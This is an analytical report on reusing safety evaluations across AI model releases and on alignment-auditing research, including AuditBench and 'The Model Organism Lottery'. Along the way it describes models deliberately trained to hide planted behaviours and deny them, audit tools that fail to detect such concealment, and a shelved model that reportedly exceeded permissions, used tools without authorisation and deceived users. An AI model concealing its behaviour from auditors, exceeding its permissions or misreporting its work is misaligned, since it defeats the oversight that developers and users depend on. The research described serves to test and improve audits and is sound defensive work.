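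The two releases had identical weights but different risks. Because Fable 5 was going to the general public, Anthropic also considered the risks that the model might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments. The European test similarly accounts for such differences in use through its condition about risk scenarios.

The weights can also be used without the safeguards. Anthropic thought that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. For that threat, the relevant results are those for Mythos 5, even if the thief took the weights from a server running Fable 5.

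Other protections depend on the product. The June card reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer website, so a company that uses the same weights with its own prompt can't assume it has the improvement. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a change in how the classifiers for frontier AI development behave, and deleted a footnote about the model's alignment under the old version of those safeguards.

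The same card also contains a less obvious transfer of results, from an earlier version of Mythos 5 to the final one. To keep refusals from hiding dangerous knowledge, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without harmlessness safeguards, for expert red teaming (attempts to draw out harmful help), uplift trials (which measure how much the model helps people) and some automated biology tests. The two versions had different weights. Anthropic didn't compare them directly, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

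This is a claim of equivalence without a margin or a measurement. It is probably right, since the versions came from one training process and Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final model. But a direct comparison of the versions on even a few of those tests would have given readers evidence to check. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again covered one model in two configurations.

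### A separate model with similar performance

Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to the case of models A and B. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work", but it is an upgrade to Opus 5, not another configuration of Fable. According to the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic repeated tests in every main area and reused mostly safeguards and overall judgements, although it could have argued that a model no better than Fable 5.1 needed little new testing.

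| Area | New evidence on Opus 5.5 | What Anthropic took from earlier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A set of evaluations, with results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1 | The list of weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold, and the biological safeguards of Fable 5 |
| Automated AI research | Capability tests, internal measures of research speed and outside testing | Mythos 5.1 as the point of comparison |
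| Cyberattacks | Internal tests, on which it met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | The safeguard policy of Opus 5 |
| Refusals and behaviour as an agent | New tests, including some without the production safeguards | Opus 5 as the main point of comparison |
| Misalignment | An automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios | The overall level of risk, from the August 2026 Risk Report |

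The new tests were worth running because nobody could have predicted their mixed results from the fact that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are about equally good at most work. When Opus 5.5 acted as a coding or computer-use agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also got the best score Anthropic had recorded on the automated audit.

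The biological judgement shows the limits of comparing a model with its predecessor. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A small difference from a reference model is much less reassuring when the reference is close to a threshold than when it is far below. If the threshold were 100 and the reference model scored 98, a candidate within 3 points of the reference could exceed it.

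Besides considering the models' overall similarity, Anthropic checked whether Opus 5.5 still had the specific weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1, and found no improvement on "several" of them. This is a better argument than a match in average scores because those weaknesses were the reason for the original finding. It would be stronger if it covered all of them.

External testing of Opus 5.5 was limited. METR (2026) had access to the model over 10 business days, half the period that the European Code suggests for most evaluations, and tested it on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It described its work as preliminary. It did not assess alignment or try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.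 Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had relied more heavily on results from its previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a set of evaluations and concludes that the model did not advance the capability frontier. For automated research, Anthropic based its finding about both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on what it called an inherited bound, the argument that because a more capable model had not reached the threshold, a less capable one could not have reached it either. This argument no longer worked when Mythos 5 went beyond the frontier, so Anthropic assessed from scratch whether that model reached the threshold.

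An inherited bound is sound if the threshold measures a capability and the new model is weaker in that capability, not just weaker overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. But in *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that the model looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were close on many everyday tasks, but Opus 5 was worse at stringing exploits together. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had deliberately avoided training it on cyber tasks, which helps to explain the gap.

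Mowshowitz also describes how Anthropic applied results from earlier models to Opus 5. It treated Opus 5 as crossing any threshold it had treated earlier models as crossing, and as below any threshold Mythos had not crossed, because it judged the two models to be roughly similar. He finds both inferences sensible, provided someone has checked that the lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. The second inference is riskier, because an error there would leave a dangerous model without safeguards it needs, while an error in the first would leave users with unnecessary safeguards.

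An inherited bound also cannot show that a model is honest or obedient, because a weaker model may be less able to deceive people but try to do so more often.

### One family name, different results

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, internal tests had found that this version was more capable at complex tasks but worse at keeping to limits set by users. It could continue a task or use outside tools without permission, and it had problems with deception.

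Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on respecting its scope and permissions and on reporting its work to users (Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*). So the new version got worse at something the September card had presented as a strength. A capability trigger would probably also have caught the model, since its capabilities had grown, but a capability test alone would not have given OpenAI a reason to withhold it.

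The result for GPT-6 Astra was already in some doubt. Thanh Niên also reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which GPT-6 Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's tests suggested the opposite. The two sets of tests may have measured different things. If so, a later model could match Astra on one set and do much worse on the other.

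A day after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation. OpenAI based its safety claims at launch on tests of the new model itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was more reliable than GPT-6 Sol at obeying explicit restrictions and avoiding unauthorised results, and that it never tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer.

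| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in a computer-use stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost, but it failed about 1.8 times as often as Astra in the stress test. The new model was a great improvement on the old Sol, but its coding score was not evidence that it was as safe as Astra.

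Both news reports make comparisons only with models that OpenAI had already released. Neither compares GPT-6.1 Sol with the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, or explains how much training the two share. If Astra's problems came from a training step that both models went through, that would be a reason to search Sol harder for the same problems. If they came from something specific to Astra, they would be little evidence about Sol.

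OpenAI groups models in its documents in several ways. It published one card for the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. When it released new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names in August 2026, it published another card, distinguished the versions by month and applied the safeguards from the original card. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix on 22 September, then reported new tests in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) when it updated them on 7 October.

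A document's form is a poor guide to how much testing is behind it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It has its own sections on refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations and alignment, although its title suggests a short note to an older assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next flagship, contains a separate Preparedness assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities.

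On 29 September OpenAI also added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. Dots are built on existing capabilities, so many of Astra's results should still be relevant. But an agent that runs all the time has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one request, and Gringras's experiments with scaffolds are a reason not to assume that results carry over unchanged.

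The Astra card warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time. This warning applies to all such reuse. The scores the card reprints for earlier models may also come from later versions of those models. Developers can address this by running the reference model and the candidate on the same version of the test. OpenAI did this after updating some of its alignment evaluations, adding Astra's results on the new versions to the appendix. It also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test, an error that would have distorted any comparison using the old scores.

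### Why developers reuse results, and the objection to it

Developers reuse results because full testing is slow and needs specialists who are hard to find. For the June card, Anthropic's trial of catastrophic biological scenarios used five teams of three people. A chemical trual used ten chemists with doctorates, seven with the model and three with only the internet. In another exercise, six biologists worked with language-model experts for 16 hours, and independent specialists graded the results. Developers would struggle to organise all this for each model when a new one comes out every three or four weeks. Much of the effort would also go into confirming that a slightly cheaper model can't do what a stronger one had already failed to do.

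Critics reply that developers choose the schedule, and that repeating a weak result makes it look stronger. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, made a related complaint about an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He argued that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal tests, and that the company had come to rely on overall impressions, including a survey of its own employees, to decide whether the model could automate research. He agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 and thought other developers' procedures were worse. Still, if the judgement about a reference model rests partly on impressions, so does the case for every later model that reuses it.

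Anthropic's Risk Reports each cover all its models at once, which helps keep reused assessments from going out of date. In June it assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and in July it used that assessment in judging Opus 5. By September its overall rating was "low", one step worse than "very low", and it cited the August report as the source. A company that revises a shared assessment can correct the inherited judgements together, instead of leaving an outdated one in each model's card.

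Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also gives training methods a role that the written triggers do not. In it, the company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and supports this with four narrower claims. One relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and another on experience with deliberately adversarial training processes. A third concerns the specific processes that produced the models in question, and the last relies on the alignment assessment.

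Only the last of these depends mainly on how the finished model behaves in tests. If Anthropic trained a new model by a very different process, it would need new evidence for the claim about specific processes, and its experience with earlier models would count for less, even if the new model passed the same tests. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that the specific processes it used produced hidden misalignment of this kind, and it lists as a limitation of its argument that propensities could change suddenly with scale.

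## AuditBench: one behaviour, four training routes

Anthropic's case that its models have no severe hidden misalignment relies partly on an alignment assessment. The value of that assessment depends on how often it would find a problem that exists. Nobody can measure this on an ordinary model, because nobody has a list of its hidden behaviours to check the findings against. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which they have deliberately trained to have a bad behaviour, so they can tell whether an audit finds it.

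In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model organism, and another team, which hasn't been told what the behaviour is, tries to identify it with a given set of tools. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its own reward system, and three of the four teams found the objective. Human teams are hard to assemble and can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can replace the human auditors as often as needed. These agents also uncovered a planted goal, and the company uses them to help audit its new models.

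An auditing game with one model organism shows how an audit performs on a model trained one way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, each trained differently, and ran the same audits on all 56 models. If audits worked equally well however a model was trained, the four versions of a behaviour should have been about equally easy to find.

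### Fourteen behaviours, each built four ways

Each model is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, and plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in most conversations, while others need a trigger. A model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when specific laws come up.

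The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they told a version of Claude Sonnet to act as a PRISM-4 that had the behaviour, and recorded 3,000 conversations designed to bring it out or test its boundaries. They fine-tuned Llama on these and on 3,000 ordinary conversations. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The documents only describe the behaviour, but Llama still adopts it when a system prompt calls the model PRISM-4.

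Many of the resulting models would admit to the behaviour. In a summary from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates on test prompts of about 9% for the transcript-trained models and 51% for the document-trained ones. A model that confesses is too easy to audit, so the researchers also trained every model to deny its behaviour. They collected confessions with an automated attack and had another model rewrite the answers so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. They then trained half of the models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other half with KTO, labelling the rewritten answers good and the original confessions bad. After KTO, the confession rates were about 1% for the transcript-trained models and 2% for the document-trained ones.

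This gives four training routes (documents then SFT, documents then KTO, transcripts then SFT, and transcripts then KTO) with 14 models on each. The routes overlap because the denial training included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, added to keep the models from losing it while they learned to deny it. Even the document-trained models therefore learned partly from examples.

### The automated auditor

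The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. Another language model compares the predictions with the actual behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of them matches. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs.

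In the default configuration, the agent can only write system prompts for the model and chat with it over one or more turns. Each of the other 12 configurations adds one tool.

| Kind of tool | What the agent can do |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box (4) | Write the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling); have the model write the user's next message (user sampling); have it continue plain text with no chat format (text completion); read reports from Petri, an automated auditor that has already tested the model |
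| Scaffolded black-box (3) | Use prefilling, user sampling or text completion in bulk, with another model writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time |
| White-box (5) | Push the model's activations towards honesty or towards confession (two kinds of steering vector); break activations into readable features (sparse autoencoder); see which words the intermediate layers favour (logit lens); get descriptions of activations from a model trained to interpret them (activation oracle) |

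### Success by training route

Averaged across tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. The base model, the list of behaviours and the audits were the same for both routes.

The easiest and hardest routes to audit differ in both stages of training, and both stages contributed to the 29-point gap between them. Document-trained models were easier to audit than transcript-trained ones, and KTO made models harder to audit than SFT did.

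Scaffolded text completion was the best tool on the document-trained models, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document routes. This is probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour can produce more such text when asked to continue a document instead of answering a question. The tool picks up traces of how the model learned the behaviour, which a model trained without such documents might not have.

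On the models trained with transcripts and KTO, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. Each tool had 224 runs on this route, so a gain of 2.1 points is about five extra successes and could easily be chance. The losses may also be chance, because a slightly lucky set of default runs would make most of the tools look harmful. The safer conclusion is that none of the tools made much difference on the hardest models.

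White-box tools often helped on the easiest route. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour of the model that opposed AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to governance and regulation, and in 14 with the activation oracle. With scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, it succeeded in 15. These gains did not carry over to transcript-trained models or to those trained with KTO, where tools that had helped on easier models often lowered the success rate.

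Contextual optimism shows the opposite pattern: white-box tools did not help, but a black-box tool, scaffolded user sampling, worked on both kinds of model. When the agent used it, the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested users from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT.

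The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Petri's reports correctly described a model that grows steadily more enthusiastic, but the agent mistook the behaviour for sycophancy. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. The tool lowered the success rate by 11 points even on the easiest route.

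### What a clean audit is worth

These detection rates let us estimate how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour of this kind and that the audit never raises a false alarm. AuditBench doesn't provide either figure.

Of 1,000 models, 100 would then have a hidden behaviour. An audit with a detection rate of 51.3% would catch about 51 of them and pass the other 49, along with the 900 sound models. The chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden behaviour is therefore about 5.1% (48.7/948.7, using unrounded counts). For any detection rate d, the chance is 0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]. The last column of the table gives the same chance for an audit that wrongly flags 20% of sound models.

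| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit | The same, with 20% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22.2% | Transcripts then KTO, average across tools | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| 51.3% | Documents then SFT, average across tools | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 86.6% | Scaffolded text completion on document-trained models | 1.5% | 1.8% |

At the lowest detection rate, a clean audit reduces the chance of a hidden behaviour only from 10% to 8%. The starting figure of 10% is arbitrary, but if there are no false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds by 1 − d, where d is the detection rate, whatever the odds were before. That factor is about 0.78 for the hardest models and 0.13 for the best tool on document-trained ones.

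False alarms make a clean result less informative because fewer sound models receive one. If an audit flagged sound models as often as bad ones, a clean result would be no evidence that a model is sound. AuditBench can't measure the false alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent must always make ten predictions. In a real audit, there is no answer key to show which of the ten is right, or whether any of them is.

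*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence from outside AuditBench. A person and an auditing agent together audited models that might be trying to sabotage Anthropic. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Two harmless models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 78% at the 95% level. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, so this audit was easier than those in AuditBench.

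An average detection rate can also hide large differences between behaviours. Suppose an audit always finds half of all hidden behaviours, because they are as obvious as flattery, and never finds the other half, because they are too well concealed. The average detection rate is then 50%, and a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 5.3%. All of the remaining risk comes from the behaviours the audit never finds, so repeating it 100 times would not reduce that risk. Real audits are less extreme, but AuditBench's default agent reliably found flattery and rarely found contextual optimism.

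Someone extending a certificate could underestimate the risk by using a detection rate measured on models trained a different way. If an auditor applies a detection rate of 86.6%, measured on document-trained models, to a clean result on a model trained with transcripts and KTO, they would put the remaining risk at 1.5% under the assumptions above. Something close to 8% would be more realistic, because the audit is a much weaker test of the second kind of model.

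### How much of the gap comes from training

All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did, on a scale of 1 to 10 over 50 test scenarios. But AuditBench did not make the behaviour equally strong across the four training routes. If document-trained models flattered users more often than transcript-trained ones, the agent had more chances to notice, and that would explain part of the gap. To address this, a later experiment with seven training methods, described in the next section, kept the behaviour equally strong across methods.

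Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to test a new audit method on the smaller versions of the models, which Sheshadri and colleagues built on Qwen3-14B. They first checked whether each model showed its planted behaviour clearly more than the original Qwen did, and only 7 of 13 passed. They did not run this check on the Llama models behind the main results, but the finding is a reason to check that a model organism shows its planted behaviour before counting a failed audit against the auditor.

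Tool development may also have favoured some routes. The researchers adjusted their tools on 12 models that covered six of the behaviours and all used SFT for denial training. Tools adjusted on KTO models might have done better on the hardest route.

After the first round of KTO training, the researchers found in a quality check that some models had picked up an unplanned behaviour. They didn't stop at the end of an answer and went on to invent the user's reply. This happened because, on average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a test aimed at the fault. The audit success figures given here come from the corrected version, while the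 confession rates come from the earlier summary.

All of the models are narrow fine-tunes, in which brief extra training added one behaviour to a finished model. Such training leaves compact traces that may be easier to find than a tendency that develops gradually over a whole training run. The main results also come from one base model, and the same tools might work differently on others. For both reasons, neither 22.2% nor 51.3% is a reliable estimate of the detection rate for a commercial model. The comparison between routes is more useful than either figure, because it shows that a detection rate measured on models trained by one route can be far too high for models trained by another.

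### Do auditors need to see inside the model?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than a model's answers. White-box access gives them the model's weights and activations and lets them fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the model was developed, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

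Part of the argument is that a model can receive far too many inputs for anyone to test them all. A finite set of questions can reveal failures but can't rule out others, whereas internal evidence might cover whole classes of input at once. For example, if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' political views than a long series of even-handed answers.

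*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box testing a larger role, arguing that it provides concrete evidence of how a system will behave in practice and that the same tests work regardless of a system's internals. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

AuditBench seems to favour black-box auditing, because the scaffolded black-box tools did best overall and beat the white-box tools even where white-box tools helped most. Casper and colleagues had already accepted that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and they can fairly reply that an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool. But AuditBench shows that extra access can make an audit worse if it distracts an auditor who has limited time. The benefit of white-box access depends on how well the auditor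 uses it, and a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the same activations.

The black-box tools that did best need more access than many outside auditors have. Text completion and user sampling work only if the auditor controls the raw format of the prompt. Most commercial interfaces offer something close to the default agent's tools, so an outsider limited to ordinary chat would be in much the same position as that agent, which found the opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts.

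AuditBench also left out some of the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues consider most valuable, including fine-tuning and attacks guided by the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability.

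Kane and colleagues provide evidence that fine-tuning can reveal hidden behaviour that prompts miss. They built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers, plus five controls without the hidden behaviour. The five models leaked the behaviour no more often than the controls under ten prompt-based attacks, with 100 answers per model for each attack. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on open examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of its parameters. The models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than their controls. The method also distinguished the seven AuditBench models that had passed the check from the original Qwen.

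This result is directly relevant to the dispute because prompting had made the paired models look the same. An important limit of the method is that the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour to write the training examples, although for the AuditBench models examples on a related topic were enough. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. They note that a developer could offer this kind of fine-tuning through an interface without handing over the weights, so auditors who otherwise have only black-box access could use it.

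AuditBench most clearly supports what Casper and colleagues argue about outside-the-box access. An auditor who knew a model had learned from documents could start with scaffolded text completion and expect to find most planted behaviours. If the training records showed transcripts and KTO instead, the auditor would know that all 12 tools had added almost nothing on such models, and that a clean result would be weak evidence.

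## Matched behaviour, seven training methods

AuditBench's 29-point gap between training routes might arise partly because some models showed the behaviour more strongly than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this doubt by using seven methods to train small language models to show the same behaviour about equally often. They then measured how easily white-box tools could find the behaviour.

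### Making the behaviour equal

Szablewski and colleagues call each planted behaviour a quirk. All three quirks are harmless. CakeBake models give false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F. ItalianFood models favour Italian dishes when discussing food, and MilitarySubmarine models mention submarines when discussing military subjects.

The researchers used two open models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Six of the seven methods are post-hoc, meaning they add the quirk to a finished model. They use DPO, transcripts or synthetic documents, each alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

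The seventh method, integrated DPO, adds the quirk earlier. OLMo's developers published the roughly 378,000 preference pairs used to train it, so the researchers could rerun that stage with less than 2.5% of the data changed or added to favour the quirk. This is closer to how a commercial model might acquire an unwanted behaviour, from a small part of a large and otherwise ordinary dataset. The integrated submarine model was trained on 385,283 examples, while post-hoc DPO without mixing needed only 368 for a similar effect.

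Combining seven training methods, three quirks and two base models gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo models with the cake quirk, with the training data in a different order, and five use regenerated data for the submarine quirk, for a total of 61.

To compare the models fairly, the researchers measured each one's quirk expression rate, the share of its responses to 435 prompts on the trigger subject that showed the quirk, as judged by another language model. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until each variant's rate was close to that of the integrated one. On OLMo, the resulting rates were 23–31% for cakes, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. The unmodified model's rates were 3%, 3% and 21%.

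In the main comparison, every variant was within 6 points of the integrated one except two OLMo cake models trained on documents, which were 6.2 and 7.2 points below it. This is a close match, but it would not pass a strict equivalence test. Each cake rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so if we treat the samples as independent, the 90% interval for the difference between two models extends about 5 points either side of the observed difference. Any two cake models whose measured rates differed by more than about 1 point would therefore fail at a 6-point margin. Six points is also a wide margin for a rare quirk. The Italian food rates fit within it even though the highest, 14.5%, is about 1.6 times the lowest, 9.2%.

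The researchers ran two further checks for differences outside the trigger subject. On 1,000 general prompts, no trained variant in the main results showed its quirk more than 1.0% of the time. The researchers also asked a language model that didn't know the quirks to guess them from answers to unrelated requests. It nearly always failed, except on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, where it did moderately well. The researchers left these models and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results because an auditor could have found the quirk without looking inside the model.

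### Four ways to look inside

Each of the four white-box methods first runs the quirky model and a clean earlier version of it on the same text, then subtracts one set of activations from the other. The difference is the effect of the later training, including the quirk.

The researchers gave an activation oracle the differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk. Another model, which had not been told the quirk, used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the training had added. The score is the share of judges' verdicts that counted the guess as correct.

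Steering exaggerates the difference. The researchers averaged the differences over 10,000 ordinary conversations into a single vector, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered requests such as "Tell me a story." If the vector represents submarines, submarines may appear in the stories. A model that had not been told the quirk compared the steered answers with normal ones and guessed what it was, and a judge rated the guess from 1 to 5.

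The logit lens converts the differences directly into words by passing them through the last step a model uses to choose its next word. The score is the total probability of the quirk-related words among the top 100. The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, which makes the early layers easier to read. For both lenses, the judge knows the quirk when picking the related words, so the scores measure whether the information is present. An auditor who didn't know what to look for might still miss it.

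### How much the training method mattered

The table gives the logit lens results for two of the quirks on OLMo, using the best of the three layers tested for each model.

| Training method | Submarines: expression rate | Submarines: logit lens | Cakes: expression rate | Cakes: logit lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 30.6% | 0.20% |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% | 29.7% | 0.03% |
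| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 28.5% | 0.07% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% | 29.0% | 0.01% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 30.6% | 0.04% |
| Documents, mixed | excluded | excluded | 24.4% | 2.1% |
| Documents, unmixed | excluded | excluded | 23.4% | 2.4% |

The integrated submarine model showed its quirk most often but scored about a twentieth as high as the model trained on unmixed transcripts. Among the cake models, the two trained on documents showed the quirk least often but scored at least ten times higher than any other. The remaining differences in behaviour therefore can't explain the largest gaps in score, because the higher-scoring models showed the quirk less often.

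The ranking of methods also differed between quirks. Training on unmixed transcripts produced by far the most readable submarine model, but a cake model that was barely readable with the lens. Many scores as low as those for the cake models are probably noise. An auditor who had concluded from the submarine model that transcript training is easy to detect would have been wrong about the cake model.

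Integrated DPO was the most consistent method. It had essentially the lowest or second-lowest activation oracle and steering scores for every quirk on both base models. Szablewski and colleagues note an exception for Italian food, where the integrated model had the highest logit lens score, 2.4%. But that score came from a middle layer, where every Italian-food score is at or below the noise level according to their appendix, so it may not be a real exception.

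Other choices about how the models were built also mattered. Switching from OLMo to Gemma left the ranking of methods much the same for Italian food but changed it substantially for cakes. When the researchers regenerated the submarine training data with a language model instead of adapting existing conversations, the models were generally harder to read. This was true even of the two post-hoc DPO models, which showed the quirk slightly more often than the originals.

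The researchers retrained the OLMo cake models with the training data in two more random orders, and most scores barely changed. Even the outliers varied much less across orders than scores did across methods. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for the main results, although the tools already read the cake quirk poorly, which left little room for its scores to vary.

Outside auditors of a commercial model often have no clean earlier version to compare it with. Without one, the tools generally did worse and the pattern changed. For Italian food, the activation oracle's scores were about the same for all the training methods. An auditor could instead subtract the reference model's activations from the candidate's if the two had the same architecture, but a flaw that both models shared would then largely cancel out.

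How much this matters for a certificate depends on what the certificate claims. If it states only how often a model shows a known behaviour on a given set of prompts, these models should get roughly the same certificate, because the researchers built them to behave alike. If it states that an auditor looked for hidden behaviours and found none, the same search can be much less effective on one model than on another that behaves the same way.

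### Distilled models were harder to read

The researchers also made 96 students by distillation, the method that produced model B in the earlier example. Each teacher answered prompts about its trigger subject, and a clean model was trained on all the answers, whether or not they showed the quirk. OLMo teachers had Gemma students and vice versa, to avoid subliminal learning (covered in a later section), in which a student picks up a trait from data that does not display it.

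The researchers tried to match each student's expression rate to its teacher's. They excluded nine students from the main results, eight because their teachers were among the excluded submarine models and one because its answers were incoherent.

| Models | Average activation oracle score |
| --- | --- |
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly by integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students of directly trained teachers | 16.3% |
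| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Students were about two and a half times harder to read than directly trained models with the same architecture, and their average readability was lower for every quirk on both base models. Behaviour was less closely matched here. For example, one OLMo student mentioned submarines in 66.9% of its responses, compared with 77.5% for its teacher. But gaps of that size are unlikely to explain such a large drop in readability, since readability did not follow the expression rate in the main comparison.

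Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student would not pick up that style, because it learns the quirk from the teacher's ordinary answers.

Distillation does not always hide a quirk, however. The researchers also created teachers by instructing an unmodified model to show the quirk, and the students of these teachers had high oracle scores. But some of these teachers showed their quirks in up to 12.5% of their responses to unrelated prompts, and some of the students were easy to identify from their answers alone. This makes it hard to know how much of the difference comes from the way the teacher was made.

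We can roughly estimate the effect by using the oracle scores as detection rates in the earlier AuditBench calculation, with a 10% starting chance of a quirk and no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of a quirk would be 6.1% for a directly trained model, 8.5% for a student and 9.5% for a student of a DPO-trained teacher. A clean audit of the last kind of model would therefore be almost useless, because it would lower the chance of a quirk by only half a percentage point.

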